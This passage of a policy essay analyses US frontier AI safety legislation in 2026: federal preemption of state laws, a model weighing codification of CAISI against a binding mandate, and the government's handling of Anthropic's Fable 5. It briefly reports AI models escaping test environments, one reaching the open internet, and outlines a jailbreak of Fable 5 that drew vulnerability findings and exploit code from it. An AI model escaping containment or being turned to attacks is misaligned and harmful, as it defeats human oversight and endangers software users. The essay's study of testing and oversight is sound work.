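ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for private assessors would take years to set up, while preemption would take effect immediately. He was right about the gap, but it is narrower for audits than his statement implies. The yearly compliance audit does not need a licensed assessor and would begin by January 2028, the same year Illinois will start requiring audits. Assessments of whether a company's precautions are adequate might take years to begin, but no state requires those yet.

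That assessment might also never begin. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting the first license. The duty to hire an assessor would start up to a year after that first license. A Commerce secretary who disliked the system could delay it indefinitely while the limit on the states stayed in force. The administration's treatment of CAISI makes such a delay a realistic possibility.

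Congress could fix most of this by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty took effect. California's framework rule would then end in January 2028, when the federal one began. Until licensed assessors started work, states could still require audits of whether precautions were adequate.

### The case for taking the deal

In statements released by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, several of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors stressed uniformity. Trahan argued developers should have one clear national standard, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said tying the act's duties to spending on AI would spare startups.

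Other sponsors talked about urgency. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, compared the situation to a "four-alarm fire". He conceded that the bill was imperfect and only a first step, but thought it could pass in the current Congress. That argument looks weaker now, since the bill made no recorded progress after its introduction.

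AI companies and their allies, including OpenAI and Leading the Future, have also argued for national rules rather than state ones. A company subject to many state laws must track different definitions and deadlines, and a large company can afford the lawyers more easily than a small one.

For catastrophic risk, though, the patchwork is still small. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and New York's closely follows California's. Industry has a stronger case about future laws, since more states may pass them and they may differ more. It also has a stronger case about the many other kinds of state AI law, but the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves those alone.

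The better argument for a federal law is that Washington can do things the states can't. Bullock thought the Commerce Department could write detailed technical rules that no state agency could match. He credited Leicht with the point that the federal government needs to build this ability. Even if the department did this badly at first, a later administration that took the risks more seriously could use the legal powers. Bullock acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little sign of taking them seriously.

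### Where Bullock, ARI and Leicht disagree

All three want federal safety rules, and none defends the states' right to regulate AI as an end in itself. They disagree about how valuable the June draft was and how advocates should have treated the people who wrote it.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects and leaves other state laws alone. With that change, he thought most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral. He also thought the draft's broader preemption was a political mistake because it would override state child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, and give those supporters nothing in return.

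Bullock's other objection was that the draft might lock in rules that suited the models of 2026 but not later, stronger ones. States have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has, so he did not want to rule out state legislation. The draft's three-year limit reduced the risk of lock-in. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to his one-to-one trade, but it has no expiry date, which would make the lock-in worse.

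ARI welcomed some of the changes in the FRONTIER Act and asked for more. Besides the timing, Carson objected to making the limit on states permanent and to loose drafting that might block laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. He also disliked letting developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it, since they have a strong incentive to say yes. The government could step in only if the risk was imminent.

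ARI had been harsher about the June draft. Leicht, who objected to ARI's ads against Trahan, thought that advocates who rejected the draft outright had thrown away a real gain for safety and would scare off future sponsors, since a member of Congress who supports no AI bill attracts no such ads.

So far there is little sign that the ads had this effect. Trahan did not back away, and four more House members, two from each party, joined her and Obernolte in sponsoring the July bill. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing. But any legislator the ads scared off would probably not have said so in public.

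Criticism also seems to have improved the offer. Peters said he had supported the first draft to develop a better bill, and credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping produce it. This supports proposing changes over simply opposing the bill, but it does not show which kind of criticism had more influence. Private suggestions might have been enough, or the sponsors might have ignored them without public pressure.

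### The bet behind a refusal

Advocates who turn down a bill they think is better than nothing are betting that they can get a better one later. Suppose they value the present situation at 0, the bill on offer at 20 and a better bill at 50. Refusing makes sense if the better bill has more than a 40 percent chance of passing, because 40 percent of 50 is 20. If there is also a 20 percent chance that Congress will later block state laws and give nothing in return, an outcome they value at -30, the better bill needs more than a 52 percent chance of passing.

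Someone who thinks the bill would do harm does not need to make this bet. If the bill is worth −10, advocates should oppose it even if no other offer ever comes. Bullock thought the June draft would do harm, while Leicht thought it was a gain. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how much damage the draft's broad preemption would do, and only partly about how Congress will behave.

The first seven weeks after the draft partly tested the bet. The July bill blocked far fewer kinds of state law, shortened the deadline for incident reports and added a power to halt dangerous models. But it also dropped the $100 million a year for CAISI and the three-year expiry date. Advocates who cared most about CAISI would have preferred the June draft.

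Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the chance of a stronger bill but may not improve the chance that one becomes law. Supporters would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants to limit state AI laws. He could refuse to sign a bill without broad preemption, and Democrats who opposed that in 2026 would have little reason to accept it.

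The next Congress will provide better evidence on whether refusal was wise. Refusal would look wise if lawmakers passed similar federal duties and either let the state laws continue until those duties took effect or allowed states to go further. It would also look wise if Congress did nothing but several states passed strong laws that the 2026 bills would have blocked. Adequacy assessments or a release ban in California would count, though the FRONTIER Act might not have blocked a ban.

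Refusing the trade would look like a mistake if Congress attached preemption to a spending bill with weaker duties or none, or if the Justice Department persuaded courts to strike down the state laws before any federal law replaced them. It would also look like a mistake if Congress deadlocked for two years and states passed no new laws, because developers would have avoided the federal audits and emergency powers offered in 2026. Even then, advocates could not be sure that accepting would have worked, because the FRONTIER Act never got a recorded committee vote and safety groups were not the only opponents of preemption.

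## Which choice does better if powerful AI arrives soon?

Advocates who expect AI to be able to transform society or cause catastrophe within a few years have to consider how long each measure would take to work, as well as how likely it is to pass. Their timelines can support putting either measure first. A bill to strengthen the testing institute might show results quickly because the institute already exists. But if only one law can take effect in time, advocates may prefer a binding mandate.

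### Forecasts and lead times

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive range from a couple of years to several decades. In July 2026 Bullock thought AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. He did not say which date he thought most likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the US government to take over the development of transformative AI from private companies, starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock discussed his forecast but did not share his certainty.

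AI researchers have tended to give later dates. In a late 2023 survey, the combined estimate of 2,778 researchers was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060. Because the estimate moved 13 years in one year, it is a poor basis for a plan that works only if powerful AI arrives on a particular date.

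Lead times are easier to measure.

| Measure | Start | Law signed or access agreed | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Bill introduced January 2025 | September 2025 | Duties from January 2026 | 12 months |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Bill introduced March 2025 | December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | Duties from January 2027 | 22 months |
| AISI, now CAISI | Announced November 2023 | August 2024 | First joint evaluation published November 2024 | 12 months |
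| Codifying the institute | Senate bill introduced April 2024 | Not passed | Not in use | Over 31 months so far |

SB 53 took almost two years to take effect, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the earlier bill on which its sponsors spent most of 2024. Large developers needed little time to prepare because most of them were already publishing the documents it required. Audits take longer. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, but the first audits under it are not due until 2028.

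The institute took about a year to produce its first public results. According to a timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project, developers agreed to give it access ten months after the Commerce Department announced it, and its first joint evaluation with the British institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out that November.

If Congress codified CAISI, nobody would have to repeat that first year, because the staff are already at work. A statute would mainly make its position more secure and perhaps bring it more money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan on preparing for advanced AI, and $26 million for a limited version that would run basic evaluations and do little with industry or other countries. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was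 close to the lower figure, at $27 million, but officials wrote it before seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do.

IFP expected most of the early technical work to go into building tests, some of which could then run for years with few changes. The same money could therefore be worth much more a year before a crisis than during one.

The executive branch set up the institute quickly, but the campaign to codify it has already taken longer than either state needed to pass a mandate, so voluntary measures are not always as quick as people commonly assume. Part of the difference is that Congress moves more slowly than state legislatures, though, and it has not passed a mandate either.

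### A worked model

The numbers in this model are rough guesses, chosen to show how speed, the chance of passage and lock-in affect one another.

Suppose that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and that the median arrival date is *m* years away. A measure that takes *L* years then has a 2^(−L/m) chance of being ready in time. That chance is one half when *L* equals *m* and one quarter when *L* is twice *m*.

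The two orders then look like this:

- **Codify first.** Codification has a 50 percent chance of passing and is usable after 1.5 years. There is a 20 percent chance overall that a mandate follows it, in force after 5 years.
- **Mandate first.** A mandate has a 25 percent chance of passing and is in force after 2.5 years.

Suppose a mandate that is ready in time is worth 1 and voluntary testing is worth *v*, between 0 and 1. A mandate that follows codification adds only 1 − *v*, because voluntary testing already provides *v*.

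With a median of two years, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance of being ready in time is 2^(−1.5/2) = 0.59 for codification, 2^(−5/2) = 0.18 for the later mandate, and 2^(−2.5/2) = 0.42 for the early mandate.
2. Codify first is worth 0.5 × 0.59 × *v* + 0.2 × 0.18 × (1 − *v*), or about 0.035 + 0.262*v*.
3. Mandate first is worth 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.105.
4. The two are equal when 0.262*v* = 0.070, so codify first wins if *v* is more than about 0.27.

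With a median of ten years, the three chances rise to 0.90, 0.71 and 0.84. Codify first is worth about 0.141 + 0.309*v* and mandate first about 0.210, so the threshold for *v* is 0.22. Short timelines make codify first slightly harder to justify because its second step is slow. But the difference between 0.22 and 0.27 is small compared with how much people disagree about the value of voluntary testing.

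Now suppose lock-in is severe, so that passing the voluntary law cuts the chance of a later mandate from 20 percent to 5 percent. The threshold for *v* rises to 0.33 if the median time until powerful AI arrives is two years, and to 0.42 if it is ten. Someone who put *v* at 0.35 would still codify first with the two-year median, but would push for the mandate with the ten-year median.

Lock-in matters less on the short timeline because the later mandate would probably have come too late anyway. If lock-in lowers the mandate's chance of passing by 15 percentage points, the chance of having it in time falls by 0.15 × 0.18, or about 0.03, when the median is two years, and by 0.15 × 0.71, or about 0.11, when the median is ten years. Advocates who expect powerful AI soon should therefore worry less about how a weak law affects later campaigns and more about whether their first law will do any good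 by itself.

Other assumptions can affect the result more than lock-in does. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value of *v* above which codifying first does better.

| Assumption | Median 2 years | Median 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| As stated above | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Lock-in cuts the later mandate to 5% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| An early mandate has a 35% chance of passing | 0.43 | 0.49 |
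| An early mandate is in force after 1 year | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Mandate first also leaves a 25% chance of codification alone, usable after 3 years | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The fourth row assumes that a federal mandate could take effect as quickly as SB 53. In that case, advocates with a two-year median should codify first only if voluntary testing is worth more than half as much as the mandate. Long phase-in periods therefore reduce a mandate's value most for people with short timelines.

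The last row allows advocates who fail to get a mandate to fall back on codification, whereas the basic model unfairly leaves them with nothing. The fallback is plausible because, in the experiments on carbon taxes and nudges, people who considered the strict policy first were just as willing to adopt the mild one. Including this fallback weakens the case for codifying first, particularly if there is plenty of time.

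### What the model leaves out

The value of *v* is the hardest number to estimate. It could be low because CAISI already tests models without a statute, so advocates should count only what codification would add, which could be much less than the value of testing itself. But a weak mandate would raise *v*. If the mandate only requires companies to publish plans they would have published anyway, a well-funded testing center could easily be worth more than a quarter as much.

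The model also counts a measure as fully effective if it arrives a day early and worthless if it arrives a day late. In practice, offices need time to learn, and rules could still help after the first dangerous systems appear.

More seriously, it assumes that the chance of passing a law does not depend on how fast AI improves. Bullock expected AI's growing risks to make stricter state laws possible. If he is right, short timelines bring frightening events sooner and raise the chance of a mandate, as in the table's third row. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since alarm over AI moved officials to act within weeks but Congress passed nothing.

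### The June order on voluntary review

Despite more than a year of warnings that AI would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks, the federal government was "largely unprepared" when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, according to IFP. The White House hastily set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the model's release, the agency responsible for protecting the country's critical infrastructure from cyberattack still did not have access to it.

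The administration turned first to CAISI, announcing on May 5 that the institute had new testing agreements with three developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Officials were also preparing an executive order on access to new models before their release.

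President Trump was due to sign a broad version of the executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. His former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives had reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On June 2, he signed an order requesting at most 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*).

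The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework and a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Officials finalized the tests in August, completing the scheme about four months after the administration became alarmed. None of the legislation in the table above moved nearly that fast.

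Existing capacity had some influence on the order's design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with several parts of government, including CAISI, as officials developed the order's approach. That approach also resembles CAISI's agreements with developers, who had been offering it unreleased models since 2024.

But the order does not name CAISI, although the administration borrowed the center's method and the center already had testers who worked on cyber risks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

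The order also shows the weakness of rules made without Congress. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it, then set up his voluntary review 17 months later. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* called this a full circle. The federal requirement could have helped officials prepare for Mythos, but it was gone well before the model existed.

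### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defense.

Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's contact in the administration was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

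On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export-control powers of its kind. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

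The order ended the National Security Agency's use of Mythos 5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On June 26 the administration let about 100 organizations resume using the model. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the market the next day.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is correct, the government removed a product from the market for more than two weeks over a capability that older products already had.

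Expert testers could have told officials whether the method gave attackers anything new. CAISI had apparently already tested the model, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer found little sign that the center's work affected the decision. The affair counts against the idea that a government with enough expertise will decide well.

CAISI was more useful in the weeks that followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, to block the method Amazon had found. The company says the filter stops the method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

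Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". CAISI's tests gave him technical grounds for lifting the controls. But Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were also pressing Commerce to help restore access, so the tests may not have been the reason.

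Lutnick's word "approve" suggests licensing, although the order the president had signed on June 2 expressly did not authorize a licensing system. By the end of the month, the administration had stopped and then cleared two Anthropic models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Bullock called the decision on Fable a de facto licensing regime, and criticized the government for relying on powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

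A codified CAISI would probably not have prevented this. The House bill would secure the center's place and funding, but it would not require the Commerce secretary to wait for its findings. A mandate might not have helped either, unless it set out when and how officials could restrict a model. Laws such as California's SB 53 contain no such procedure. SB 53 had been in force for five months by then, and it gave the state no say in whether Fable 5 stayed on the market.

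The affair also showed that governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily someone could find it and use it. CAISI writes such standards as part of its ordinary work, and needs no power over developers to do so. If officials had shared a common scale in June, they might at least have had to explain why a low-scoring jailbreak justified a ban.

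### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

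The accord set no dates, but the companies accepted some in early December after meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan listed them. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

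The voluntary route is much faster if the companies keep to these dates. They would then have auditors three months after signing the accord and at least a year before Illinois requires an audit.

But hiring an auditor does not mean a company will pass the audit. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, no statute defines what the auditors must examine, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not among the six companies. The accord could still help a mandate work sooner, because auditors who start in January 2027 will have a year's practice before the Illinois requirement begins.

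CAISI has no visible part in this arrangement. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and nobody from the center appears in Stan's account of the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, does appear, and the administration was planning to assign some of CAISI's senior staff to him. Those staff may influence the audits through him, but they would do so as White House advisers, and the institute that advocates want to codify would have no role.

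### Does capacity have to exist before a crisis?

The events of 2026 support part of Winter and Bullock's argument that a government must build capacity before the danger is obvious. CAISI could test Fable 5's safeguards within days because it already had staff, tools and a working relationship with Anthropic, which had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. A new office could not have done the same in June.

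A second example is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. CAISI and its British counterpart published an early assessment the same month, which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. In August the model escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat. CAISI's staff had quickly identified a real problem, and the published assessment shows that the pause on public reports was evidently not complete.

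The Kimi K3 case also favors the institute because CAISI could test the model without permission, since anyone can download it. A US law requiring audits of American companies would not have covered it, because its developer is outside the United States.

Khanna was less impressed with the center's condition. It had an acting director and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's own plan called for it to study them. The center's capacity declined in 2026 just as demand for it was rising, so advocates cannot assume that an institute funded in 2026 will be ready in 2030.

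Defenders of the capacity argument can fairly reply that CAISI has never had enough money to test it. Its $15 million was less than a fifth of the $84 million IFP thought it needed. With the full amount, it might have had staff in more of the meetings where officials made decisions. The British institute appears to have more influence on its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, Transformer noted. Money probably helped, but so did the government's desire for the institute's advice.

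### Can the states act in time?

Sneha Revanur of Encode told 80,000 Hours that the California and New York laws were building regulatory capacity that could "activate on short timelines" if the federal government did nothing.

States pass laws faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law while Congress was considering whether to codify the institute. State laws can also save other drafters time. According to Bullock, some of the disclosure rules in the draft Great American AI Act copy California's SB 53 almost word for word.

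Using those laws in an emergency would be harder. The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027, and none of the three lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. To stop a release, a state would have to pass a new bill or rely on its general legal powers. Bullock also thought only the federal government could realistically be trusted with complex national security work.

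For someone who expects powerful AI soon, the states' advantage is therefore mostly that they can put simple duties into force quickly. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. A state could require more detailed safety plans or earlier audits just as quickly. It could not build a classified testing program that fast, and California would struggle to build one even in three years.

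### What if neither is fast enough?

If there are even odds of powerful AI by the end of 2028, codifying first gives advocates about a 30 percent chance in the model of having the strengthened institute ready in time, and about a 4 percent chance of having a mandate. Pressing for the mandate first gives them about an 11 percent chance of having it in time. Under either order, the most likely result is that neither law is in place in time.

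Officials would then improvise, as they did in June. Bullock expected them to act case by case, through the security agencies and on doubtful legal grounds, unless Congress provided something better. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August lawmakers were already attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

Having a bill ready did not change that. Obernolte and Trahan published the draft Great American AI Act two days after the June order (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*) and eight days before the government acted against Fable 5. Attention to AI safety in Washington had rarely been higher. Six months later, neither that draft nor its successor had received a recorded committee vote. A prepared bill is still useful, but this was a fairly good test of whether a shock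 would quickly carry one through Congress, and so far it has not, though a shock that hurt people might.

If powerful AI arrives soon, the quickest measures become more attractive, including some that need no new law. IFP pointed out that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories, and could move some of that money to CAISI. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses that could pay for equipment or extra staff. Officials could do both within months, without waiting for Congress to pass an authorization and then approve the money.

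Advocates can also shorten the delay before parts of a mandate take effect. Duties that formalize what companies already do, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, can start almost at once. The FRONTIER Act's year-long wait for a federal framework is hard to justify for companies that already publish a framework under California law. Audits of whether precautions are adequate need trained people and agreed standards, so they will take longer however Congress writes the bill.

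Some people with very short timelines conclude that advocates should focus on persuading the few officials and executives who will make the decisions, rather than on ordinary legislation. The Fable affair gives this view some support, since a small group settled it in 18 days. But those officials had no agreed standard for judging the danger and no procedure to follow. Personal access to them would also be a fragile basis for safety policy, since it would last only as long as they kept their posts.
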